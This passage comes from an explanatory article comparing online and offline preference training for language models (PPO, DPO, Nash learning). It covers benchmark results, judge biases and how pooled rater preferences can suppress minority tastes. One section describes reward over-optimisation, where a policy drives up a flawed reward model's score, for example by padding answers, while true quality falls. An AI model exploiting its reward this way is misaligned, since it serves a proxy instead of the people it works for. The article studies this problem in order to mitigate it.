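This also explains how the equivalence can fail for two networks of equal size. Both can represent the same functions, but neural networks tend to need less data to learn simpler functions, and the reward model's target is simpler than the policy's. As evidence of the simpler target, Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as larger ones.

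If this explanation is right, the online gain should vanish where judging is no easier than writing. The 2026 version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests this in two ways. In the first test, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require little planning. An online round raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a reference summary that the model cannot see. Judging by that standard requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Here the online round changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

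Both results fit the prediction, but coverage theory could also explain the smaller gain in the two-word test. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so the offline pairs probably cover them better. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain by coverage, so it is better evidence for the hypothesis.

The hypothesis concerns what a network can learn from the labels, so people's ability to choose between two poems they could not have written does not show that it holds for taste. Nearly everyone shares some standards, such as that a poem about rain should mention rain and should not break off halfway through a line. A reward model can plausibly learn these from few examples, so for this part of quality the case for a separate reward model carries over from summaries to poems.

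Personal taste looks more like the ROUGE-L test. Tom's preference for unrhymed verse follows a standard that appears in neither the prompt nor the poem. Unlike a hidden reference text, his standard stays the same across prompts, so a model could learn it if it knew which labels were his, but preference pairs don't usually record who labeled them. Swamy and colleagues warn that varied raters often produce preferences that no Bradley–Terry reward can represent, for example when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They suggest models that compare two responses directly instead of scoring each one.

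A pooled reward can also be simple because it averages out disagreement. If raters split evenly between Ines's taste and Tom's, the reward model can quickly learn to give the two poems equal scores, but those scores give PPO no signal to favor the poem that either of them wants.

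## Which method gives more helpful answers in direct comparisons?

Online methods have won most direct comparisons of helpfulness, sometimes by a wide margin. The size of the margin depends a good deal on the judge, which is usually another language model. In two recent papers, changing the labels or the reference model recovered half or all of the advantage with offline data.

### The 2024 comparisons

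Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept the loss fixed and changed only where the responses came from. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses rather than an ever-wider one. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human raters and relabelled four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They trained the offline policies directly on those labels and the online policies on feedback from a smaller preference model trained on the same labels. The large model then compared each policy's answers with those of a strong baseline.

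A policy that has moved further from the reference model has had more opportunity to improve, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from that model. At a given divergence, the online policies generally did better, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Better tuning of the online runs doesn't explain the lead, because they used only one setting, while the offline results were chosen from many.

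In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the success of offline training apparently depended on how close the responses were to what the policy itself would write at that point in training. To test whether online training wins because it covers more kinds of response, they saved everything an online run had generated, shuffled it and trained offline on the result. This hardly helped, except on general chat, where offline training came close to online. They also tried better responses, having the finished online policy write both responses in every pair, but the offline policy ended up only slightly better than the starting model. Offline training did better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

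These policies had only 770 million parameters. With 11 billion, training on the shuffled responses came much closer to online training on two of three datasets, so coverage may explain more of the gap in larger models. Ordinary offline training also narrowed the gap as the policies grew, but more slowly.

The offline policies were better than the online policies at recognising good answers but worse at writing them. Used as classifiers, they picked the preferred response in 60–70% of the training pairs, while the online policies did so in less than half. During offline training, the preferred responses also became less likely, a problem called likelihood displacement. The loss can still fall when this happens if the rejected responses lose even more probability, so a falling loss is poor evidence that a model writes better.

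Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two textbook methods in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. For each of five datasets, they trained Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, with each method on the same labelled pairs. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across six categories of benchmark. It was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. In instruction following, the category closest to everyday helpfulness, it was ahead by 0.1.

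The difference is only 0.1 because PPO apparently did better on two of the category's benchmarks and worse on the third. PPO led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges open-ended answers, and it tended to lead on the first AlpacaEval too. The third benchmark, IFEval, uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions such as a word limit. If the category score is a plain average of the three, PPO must have trailed by about three points or more on IFEval. The judge preferred PPO's answers even though they probably followed checkable instructions less well.

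The choice of data had a much larger effect than the choice of method. When all models were trained with DPO, instruction-following scores ranged from 43.4 to 52.8 across fourteen sets of preference data. The best set averaged separate ratings for several aspects of each response. The same data with a single overall rating gave 51.1.

PPO and DPO differ in more than the source of responses, though. A later experiment at Meta varied only the source and found a much larger gap.

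### Changing only how fresh the responses are

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 WildChat prompts. All the DPO runs used the same reward model (Athene-RM-8B) to label response pairs, the same β and the same frozen reference model. They differed only in *s*, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses.

The team tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with two versions of GPT-4 as judges. AlpacaEval reports how often the judge prefers a model's answer to one from a fixed competitor. The team used its length-controlled version, which estimates what that rate would be if both answers were equally long.

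| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO (*s* = 10) | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO (*s* = 5) | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

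(Two column headings in the published table appear to be swapped. The arrangement here follows the form of the error margins and a second table in the paper.)

Fresh responses helped in every column, with online DPO leading offline DPO by 12 to 30 points depending on the benchmark and the judge. Slightly older responses worked nearly as well on AlpacaEval, where updating the model that writes the responses every ten steps came within two points of online DPO under both judges. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o, it fell seven points short.

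Neither the DPO loss nor GRPO is a clear winner in the table. Online DPO leads in three columns and GRPO leads in the fourth. Their KL coefficients also differed by a factor of ten, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

Repeated responses may exaggerate the offline disadvantage. A full run had 1,500 steps with 32 prompts each, so each prompt was used about 48 times. Online DPO generated new responses each time. If the offline run reused one stored set, repetition hurt its results as well as stale responses.

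The same pattern appeared in mathematics, where a program marked the answers. On the Math500 test, the starting model got 47.4% right, offline DPO 53.7% and online DPO 58.7%. Semi-online DPO, which updated the weights of the model generating the answers only every 100 steps, reached 58.9%.

### How much comes from the separate preference model?

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, emphasise a different cause, the separate preference model that labels new responses in iterative DPO. They asked how much of the benefit would remain if offline DPO used that model's judgements but no new responses.

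Their method, DP3O, first trains a preference model on the offline pairs. For each pair, this model estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the labelled winner is really preferred. DP3O mixes the estimate with the original label to get a target

$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

and trains the policy's predicted preference $p_\theta$ towards it with the loss

$$-\,t \log p_\theta - (1-t)\log(1-p_\theta)$$

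With α = 1, DP3O is ordinary DPO. Suppose Ines prefers the rhymed poem and the preference model gives that choice a 60% chance. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.8. If the policy already predicts 0.9, DPO keeps widening the gap between the two poems, while DP3O narrows it. DP3O's target suits subjective requests better than a bare label because it doesn't treat one person's vote as certain, but it still uses the same 60% estimate for everyone.

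The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B and a public dataset of conversations. A larger reward model provided the true preferences and the win rates below.

| Method | Against starting model | Against preferred responses in the data | Average | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6 | 47.9 | 63.3 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 82.7 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 84.3 | 61.1 | 72.7 | 2.67 |

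DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO and closed half of the average gap. It closed about 70% of the gap in comparisons with the starting model, but only 40% in comparisons with the stronger responses. Zhang and colleagues call the separate preference model "a key factor" and describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO. These figures support the first claim better than the second.

They also suggest why the separate model judges better. When they trained both kinds of model on randomly flipped labels, the implicit preference model (the policy itself) memorised them, while the separate model did no better than guessing. A model that cannot memorise exceptions has to learn what most labels have in common. This helps when the exceptions are mistakes, but they can also reflect a minority's taste.

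The results of Lanchantin and colleagues, who stress fresh responses, are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, who stress the preference model. At Meta, offline DPO used a separate judge and still did worse than online DPO. In the DP3O experiment, offline DPO had no such judge, and adding one closed half of the gap without any fresh responses. Fresh responses could well account for the other half. The mathematics results are consistent with this explanation, because a program judged the responses for both versions and offline DPO still did worse.

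A better reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data. The larger model was much better at picking the best of sixteen answers, but it raised PPO's AlpacaEval 2 score only from 26.1 to 26.7.

The exact shares probably don't carry over from one experiment to the other, because the models and judges differ and DP3O trains on preference probabilities, while Meta's pairs were labeled only with a winner. Training on Meta's stale responses with DP3O's soft labels would show how much of the 30 points depends on fresh responses.

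A separate preference model can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with some of the labels flipped at random.

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO, third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 39.9 | 11.3 |

Iterative DPO turns the preference model's uncertain guesses into firm labels and trains on them each round. An almost even split in people's tastes could make the preference model similarly uncertain, but the comparison with flipped labels is imperfect because they are noise rather than real disagreement.

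### Offline data that matches online training

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, GRPO and KTO, a related method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. Other models wrote the offline responses, the policy wrote the online ones, and the same reward model scored both. Online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training on AlpacaEval 2, but Liu et al. also closed this gap without fresh responses.

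They then made two changes to the offline versions:

- Every one to four steps, they replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy.
- They clipped each token's probability ratio between policy and reference model to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it entered the loss.

With both changes, offline training performed as well as online training for all three methods. Updating the reference model closed most of the gap, but clipping was needed to close the rest. For GRPO, the modified offline version ran more than six times as fast as the online one.

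In ordinary DPO, the loss depends on how far the policy has moved since training began. With a moving reference model, it depends only on how far the policy has moved in the last few steps, much like PPO's clipped ratio. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model frozen in their WildChat runs, so their result applies to ordinary DPO and may not hold with a moving reference model.

The offline responses still have to be fairly likely under the starting model. Liu and colleagues sorted them by average log probability per token and found that the lowest quarter gave clearly worse results. Responses in that quarter had a geometric mean probability per token of roughly 0.36 to 0.70. Tang and colleagues' finding about pairs that include the starting model's own responses is consistent with this. Text in a style the model would rarely write is therefore difficult to learn from offline, which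 is a problem if the aim is to teach it a new style.

Liu and colleagues explain their result with prospect theory, an account of how people judge risky choices. People overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, and the paper argues that online sampling and PPO's clipping happen to imitate this distortion. The argument assumes that people perceive the probabilities of text as they do those of money gambles, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. The modified GRPO also worked in mathematics, where perception should hardly matter, while generating new responses 64 times less often than usual. The method may well work for a simpler reason, such as the limit it puts on each step.

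Updating the reference model more often made training less stable, and in mathematics an update at every step made the reward collapse. Updating it also removes one of the defences against training too far, because the loss no longer ties the policy to its starting point.

### When further training makes answers worse

In over-optimisation, further training raises the measured reward while true quality falls. Suppose the reference model writes a plain poem 60% of the time, a good one 39%, and one padded with needless verses 1%. Their true qualities are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly, but it gives the padded poem a 2 because it has learned that raters like longer answers. The table shows the optimal policy for this reward model as β falls.

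| β | KL divergence from reference model | Average reward-model score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 2.31 | 1.56 | −0.16 |
| 0.1 | 4.59 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

The measured score rises throughout, but true quality peaks early and then falls far below its starting value because the policy ends up writing almost nothing but padded poems. Offline DPO would arrive at the same policies if its implicit reward contained the same mistake.

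Tang and colleagues found that, for both online and offline methods, quality first rose and then declined as KL divergence increased, but online methods reached a higher peak. The online preference model also became less accurate as the policy's outputs moved away from that model's training text.

Offline DPO has a further weakness. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace it to the way DPO limits movement. Let $\rho$ be the gap between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Near the start of training, when $\rho$ is small, the DPO loss for a pair is about

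$$\log 2 \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\rho \;+\; \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\rho^2$$

The middle term rewards a wider gap, and the last term restrains it. When the current policy wrote the responses, the last term pushes the policy in the same direction as the KL penalty. Offline, the responses come from the reference model, so this holds only while the policy is close to that model. In a small example with four possible responses and a low β, the last term could push the policy in the opposite direction. DPO therefore restrains an offline policy less reliably as the policy moves further from the reference model.

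Nguyen and colleagues saw the effect in a 3-billion-parameter model trained to write summaries. With β at 0.01, most versions of DPO reached their best quality after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. The proposed remedy gives more weight to pairs whose two responses the current policy is likely to write, and it caps the weights. This prevented the decline at low β. The weights shrink as the policy moves away from the data, so training gradually stops by itself. This protects quality but also keeps the policy close to the kinds of responses the reference model already produced.

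To stop training when true quality peaks, a developer has to measure true quality. That was possible in these experiments because a large reward model defined it. With real users, the developer has to rely on raters or benchmarks.

### What the win rates measure

The measured improvement from a method depends on the judge. On AlpacaEval, offline DPO improved on Meta's starting model by 26 points with GPT-4-1106 as judge and by 7 with GPT-4o. The choice of judge can also change which method ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared plain DPO with a version that discourages long answers. The modified version had a higher win rate than plain DPO when a reward model judged the answers (83.9% against 81.8%), but a lower one when GPT-4 did (58.0% against 71.1%).

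Such judges are known to favour longer responses. In Meta's open-ended experiments, responses grew longer during online and semi-online training, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model's bias towards length. They used a length-adjusted reward to choose among saved versions of each model, and AlpacaEval also corrected for length. Online training still led after both adjustments, so length alone is unlikely to explain its lead. But the reward model and the judges may share other biases, for example towards a confident tone or tidy formatting. Online training optimises the reward model's scores further than offline training does, so any shared bias would inflate its lead.

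A high win rate also doesn't make a model better at everything. After online DPO on WildChat, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge, well above Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's 43.5. But it still scored below the larger model on Arena-Hard, and its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training only on mathematics, with no preference data, raised the original model's AlpacaEval score from 32.0 to 36.2 and its Arena-Hard score from 27.8 to 34.9. The helpfulness measured by these benchmarks is therefore partly correctness, which doesn't help much in comparing two poems.

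Most of these experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, though Liu and colleagues report that their improvement persists at 27 billion. Tang and colleagues saw the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrow slowly as the models being trained got larger, and they couldn't tell whether the gap would level off. It is unknown whether a lead of 12 to 30 points would appear in a much larger model.

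Finally, a win rate averages over tastes, and a single judge may get even that average wrong. In the earlier example of a divided crowd, 60% of people prefer rhymed poems. Suppose one model always rhymes, and another gives each person the kind of poem they like. Both are compared with a baseline that rhymes half the time, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Model | Win rate among the people | Win rate with a judge who always prefers rhyme |
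|---|---|---|
| Always rhymes | 55% | 75% |
| Gives each person their preferred kind | 75% | 55% |

The judge ranks the two models in the wrong order. A test on ordinary AlpacaEval prompts could not reveal this mistake, because the judge has no information about who is asking.

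## What does each method do when people disagree?

A model trained with PPO or DPO normally has no information about who is asking, so it draws responses for every user from the same distribution. When raters disagree, training determines how often the model gives the response each side prefers. In principle, both methods fit one score per response to all the raters' pooled labels, then favour the higher-scoring response much more heavily than the raters did.

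### DPO also gives each response a single score

DPO's implicit reward also gives each response a single score, fitted to everyone's labels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that PPO and DPO with the same β still share an optimum when the labels come from people with different tastes.

Gölz and colleagues describe the fitted score as that of a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain the pooled choices but may not match any real person's.

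Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what happens to a minority when there are two possible responses. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$ to $y'$, the optimal policy under either method has the odds

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

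For the divided crowd, this gives the 58-to-1 odds calculated earlier for β = 0.1. The table shows how often the policy writes the rhymed poem for other vote splits and values of β, again with a reference model that is equally likely to write either poem.

| Raters who prefer rhyme | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
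| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The model reproduces the vote split only when β = 1. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.01, a 51% majority for one poem nearly eliminates the other from the model's output.

The reference model can offset this. If it wrote the rhymed poem only 1% of the time, the same 60% vote at β = 0.1 would multiply its odds of 1 to 99 by 58, and the trained policy would write it 37% of the time.

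Slocum and colleagues trace the amplification to the KL penalty, which uses one coefficient, β, both to keep responses likely under the reference model and to reward variety. A developer who lowers β to let the policy improve also lowers the reward for variety. They use a separate coefficient for each. If the variety coefficient is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to write rhymed and unrhymed poems, the optimal policy writes rhymed poems 60% of the time when 60% of people vote for them.

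### When the minority cares more

A vote doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one poem to the other, and this may differ from person to person. Suppose 60% of people rate the rhymed poem 0.6 and the unrhymed one 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40% rate the rhymed poem 0 and the unrhymed one 1. The average rating is 0.36 for the rhymed poem (0.6 × 0.6) and 0.70 for the unrhymed one (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1). People would be better off on average with the unrhymed poem, though most prefer the rhymed one.

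What a method can learn about this depends on how people choose. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

$$P(\text{person } i \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } y') = \sigma\big(\lambda\,[u_i(y) - u_i(y')]\big)$$

Here $u_i$ is the person's utility, which corresponds to the ratings above, and λ is the sharpness of their choices. (Gölz and colleagues write β for λ.) When λ is low, people often pick the response they like less, especially when they hardly care. When λ is very high, they nearly always pick the one they like more, however small the difference. For the two poems, with an even reference model and the KL coefficient β at 0.1, this gives:

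| λ | Comparisons the rhymed poem wins | How often the policy writes it | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 4% | 0.69 |
| 4.6 | 37% | 0.5% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 44% | 8% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 53% | 76% | 0.44 |
| 50 | 60% | 98% | 0.37 |

At λ = 10, the majority, who only slightly prefer the rhymed poem, choose it just 73% of the time, while the minority almost always choose the unrhymed one. The unrhymed poem therefore wins overall, so the votes carry some information about how strongly people feel. As λ rises, the majority also become consistent, and a slight preference comes to count as much as a strong one. The rhymed poem wins once λ exceeds about 16.

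Under this model, careful labelling can backfire. If a developer discards raters who contradict themselves, the remaining choices are more consistent but contain less information about how much people care.

Gölz and colleagues suggest that the sharpness of real choices, λ, is about 4.6 if people choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. At that value, pooled votes pick the right poem in this example, but they can still pick the wrong response in others.

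### How much average utility can a method lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, a concept from voting theory. For a given population, they divide the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility that the method delivers. In the example, a policy that always rhymes has a ratio of 0.70 to 0.36, or about 1.9. Distortion is the worst-case ratio over all possible distributions of tastes, so a distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy.

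Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes one comparison, then with many possible responses no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

even with unlimited people. The proof uses a population whose votes conceal the best response. Take λ = 4.6 and a large collection of poems. About 10.5% of people get a utility of 1 from one special poem and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets 0.05 from each ordinary poem and nothing from the special one. The few enthusiasts choose the special poem almost every time, while the many others only slightly lean against it, so every comparison comes out at 50–50. The special poem has an average utility of 0.105 and each ordinary poem 0.045, but no method can tell from these votes which poem is special.

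More comparisons per person might reveal the enthusiasts, because the same people would keep choosing the same poem. But this helps only if the method uses that pattern, and PPO and DPO don't. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still holds for both methods.

Without a KL limit, RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at most $D(\lambda)^2$. The lower bound on their distortion grows roughly as fast as λ, twice as fast as $D(\lambda)$. Nash learning from human feedback, explained below, has a distortion of exactly $D(\lambda)$, the best possible guarantee.

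| λ | Best possible guarantee, reached by Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 |

These bounds describe the worst case, and results may be much better for typical populations. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a follow-up with the subtitle "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", so researchers disagree about how serious the bounds are.

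### The score depends on what else was compared

The mythical user's ranking closely resembles the Borda count from voting theory. A response's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. When the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same pool, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's rank therefore depends on the responses it is compared with.

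Suppose raters compare the rhymed poem, the unrhymed poem and a clumsy copy of the unrhymed one, and everyone chooses consistently. The 60% who like rhyme rank the rhymed poem first and the copy last. The other 40% rank the unrhymed poem first, then the copy, then the rhymed poem. If each pair comes up equally often, the Borda scores are as follows.

| Poem | Wins against rhymed | Wins against unrhymed | Wins against copy | Borda score |
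|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymed | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Unrhymed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy copy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The unrhymed poem now ranks first, with a Bradley–Terry score about 0.3 above the rhymed poem's, although nobody's preferences have changed. At β = 0.1, with equal reference probabilities, a model trained with either PPO or DPO would produce the unrhymed poem about 21 times as often as the rhymed one. Without the copy, it would produce the rhymed poem 58 times as often as the unrhymed one.

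The change isn't necessarily for the worse. The minority rank the rhymed poem below even a clumsy copy of their favourite, which suggests they dislike it a good deal. But the reward model received this information only because the data happened to include a clumsy copy, and including a bad rhymed poem could have shifted the scores the other way.

The dependence is most dangerous when the labelled responses differ from those the policy can write. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses. A large majority love response $c$, mildly like $a$ and get nothing from $b$, while a tiny minority like only $b$. Nearly all comparisons involve $c$, which usually wins. Because of the minority, $b$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does, so $b$ gets a higher reward than $a$. The reference model hardly ever writes $c$ and the KL limit keeps it rare, so training mostly affects the balance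 between $a$ and $b$, and the policy ends up writing $b$.

With λ = 10, the minority in the proof is about one person in 2,200, and $a$ is worth about 220 times as much as $b$ on average. This case is extreme, since the data must contain $c$ tens of thousands of times as often as $a$ or $b$. The loss can grow exponentially with λ. If developers choose the two responses in a pair jointly instead of drawing them independently, the distortion of RLHF can be arbitrarily large, again in specially built cases. How well RLHF performs when the reference model itself supplies the comparisons is an open question.

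The same issue affects leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that its ranking can depend heavily on which models it pairs.

### What this means for online and offline training

Every distortion bound for RLHF also applies to DPO, because the analysis treats them as equivalent. A developer therefore can't remove the majority's advantage by switching between PPO and DPO on the same labels. Trained PPO and DPO models may still treat minorities differently, because the analysis leaves out limited data, weak networks and generalisation to new prompts, which make the methods differ in practice.

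Online training may even follow the rule more closely than offline training does. The amplification formula gives the ratio at the optimum, which is 58 to 1, so a method that gets closer to the optimum also gets closer to that ratio.

The way a reward model labels new pairs can push the odds higher still. In their experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues always used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one. If a 60–40 vote has put the rhymed poem 0.41 ahead, it is labeled as preferred every time the two poems are compared, and DPO trains on what looks like a unanimous vote. The loss on unanimous labels keeps falling as the gap widens, so training can push the policy past 98%. The same can happen in offline DPO if a reward model labels its pairs this way. Drawing each label at random with the reward model's predicted probability would keep the vote at 60–40.

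Online training also changes which responses are available to compare. If people label new responses between rounds and the developer refits the reward model, the Borda scores change with the pool. The labelled responses could then be closer to those the policy writes, which would avoid the mismatch in the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$. Minority styles could also disappear from the pool once the policy stops writing them.

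### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the single score. They train a preference model that reads two responses together and estimates the probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

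In this game, two players each pick a policy and try to win the comparison between them. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching policies alone. Since both players have the same options, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

The approach is most useful when preferences form a cycle. In an example adapted from Munos and colleagues, there are three styles of poem and three types of people. Each type cares about only one comparison and tosses a coin for the other two.

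| Type of person | Share | The comparison they care about |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | Unrhymed over rhymed |
| Second | 35% | Rhymed over haiku |
| Third | 35% | Haiku over unrhymed |

Overall, unrhymed beats rhymed with 65% of the votes, rhymed beats haiku with 67.5%, and haiku beats unrhymed with 67.5%. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A reward model scores rhymed poems slightly higher than the others, so without a KL penalty RLHF would write only rhymed poems. If the first type grew to just over a third of the population, RLHF would switch entirely to unrhymed poems. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 softens this, and with the original population the policy writes about 45% rhymed poems, 32% haiku and 23% unrhymed. The Nash policy writes 35% rhymed, 35% unrhymed and 30% haiku, and these shares change only gradually as the population changes.

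Training needs sampled opponents because the value of a response in this game depends on what the opponent writes. When the policy writes a rhymed poem, the preference model gives it 0.675 against a haiku, which is 0.175 above an even chance, but only 0.35 against an unrhymed poem, which is 0.15 below. Training has to keep sampling opponents that reflect what the policy currently does, or the policy will learn to beat an outdated opponent.

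A policy that always plays against its latest self may cycle, for example from rhymed poems to unrhymed ones to haiku and back. Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm, Nash-MD, in which the opponent is instead a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. They prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium when there is a KL penalty and the policy is a table of probabilities rather than a neural network.

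They also trained models to write summaries, with another language model as judge. The version whose opponent gave a 12.5% weight to the starting model was preferred to ordinary RLHF in 60% of comparisons. The version that played only against the fixed starting model was preferred in 15%. Munos and colleagues say they didn't aim to show that Nash learning is better than RLHF, since the two used different learned judges. The results support using a moving opponent rather than a fixed one, but they don't show how either version handles disagreement between people, because there was only one judge.

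Here the choice between online and offline training affects how a method settles disagreement. Tang and colleagues used IPO, a relative of DPO. According to Munos and colleagues, the offline version of IPO optimises against a fixed opponent, while the online version approximates a Nash equilibrium. The Nash objective doesn't require online training, however. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers have also analysed offline Nash learning.

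The better distortion bound follows from the Nash policy's guarantee of winning at least half the time against any rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. If the Nash policy had far lower average utility than that rival, it would lose most comparisons between them. This holds however developers choose the pairs, so the mismatch that caused RLHF's error about $a$ and $b$ does not cause a similar error here.

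But Nash learning doesn't generally protect minorities. With two responses and a 60–40 vote, the policy that no other policy beats always gives the majority's choice. A KL penalty softens this, as it does for RLHF, but less so as its coefficient shrinks. Nash learning also doesn't recover how strongly people feel when their choices are very sharp. In the earlier example with λ = 50, it too favours the poem with an average utility of 0.36.

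Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the whole population and not the groups within it. They tested this with people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training. For the worst-served group, the best single distribution over coffees gave on average 1.28 times the utility that Nash learning gave. A method that used group membership reduced this ratio to 1.08. Both ratios are far lower than the worst-case bounds for large λ, though choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all possible poems.

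### The impossibility result for a single reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ask how much a particular group loses when RLHF fits one reward to everyone. They compare the RLHF policy with the policy that would be best for that group alone, judging both by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty. For a group $u$ that makes up a share $\eta_u$ of the raters, they prove

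$$\text{gap}_u \;\geq\; C\,\frac{\epsilon_u\,(1-\eta_u)}{\beta^2 D^2}$$

where $\epsilon_u$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, $D$ limits the size of the features that describe a response, and $C$ collects constants that depend on the features and the policy. With two groups at 80% and 20%, the factor $1-\eta_u$ is 0.2 for the majority and 0.8 for the minority, so the guaranteed loss is four times as large for the minority.

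The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- People belong to a finite number of groups, which the training data don't identify.
- Each group's reward is a weighted sum of the same bounded features.
- The features vary enough for the constant $C$ to be above zero.
- The group differs from some comparison group more than any other group does. Otherwise $\epsilon_u$ isn't positive and the theorem gives no guaranteed loss.

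The theorem compares a shared policy with each group's own best policy. If Ines's best policy always rhymes and Tom's never does, no shared policy can match both, whichever method produced it. The theorem therefore shows that a policy trained on a single reward must fall short for distinctive groups, but not that training a shared policy another way would avoid falling short for anyone. Chakraborty and colleagues propose raising the utility of the worst-off group, which changes how the shortfall is distributed among groups.

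In one of their experiments, GPT-4 played two groups of users with different preferences, and a single reward model learned from their pooled choices.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With a majority-to-minority ratio of only 2:1, the reward model's accuracy for the minority fell below the 50% expected from random guessing. It was also below 50% at 10:1. Accuracy for the majority improved little.

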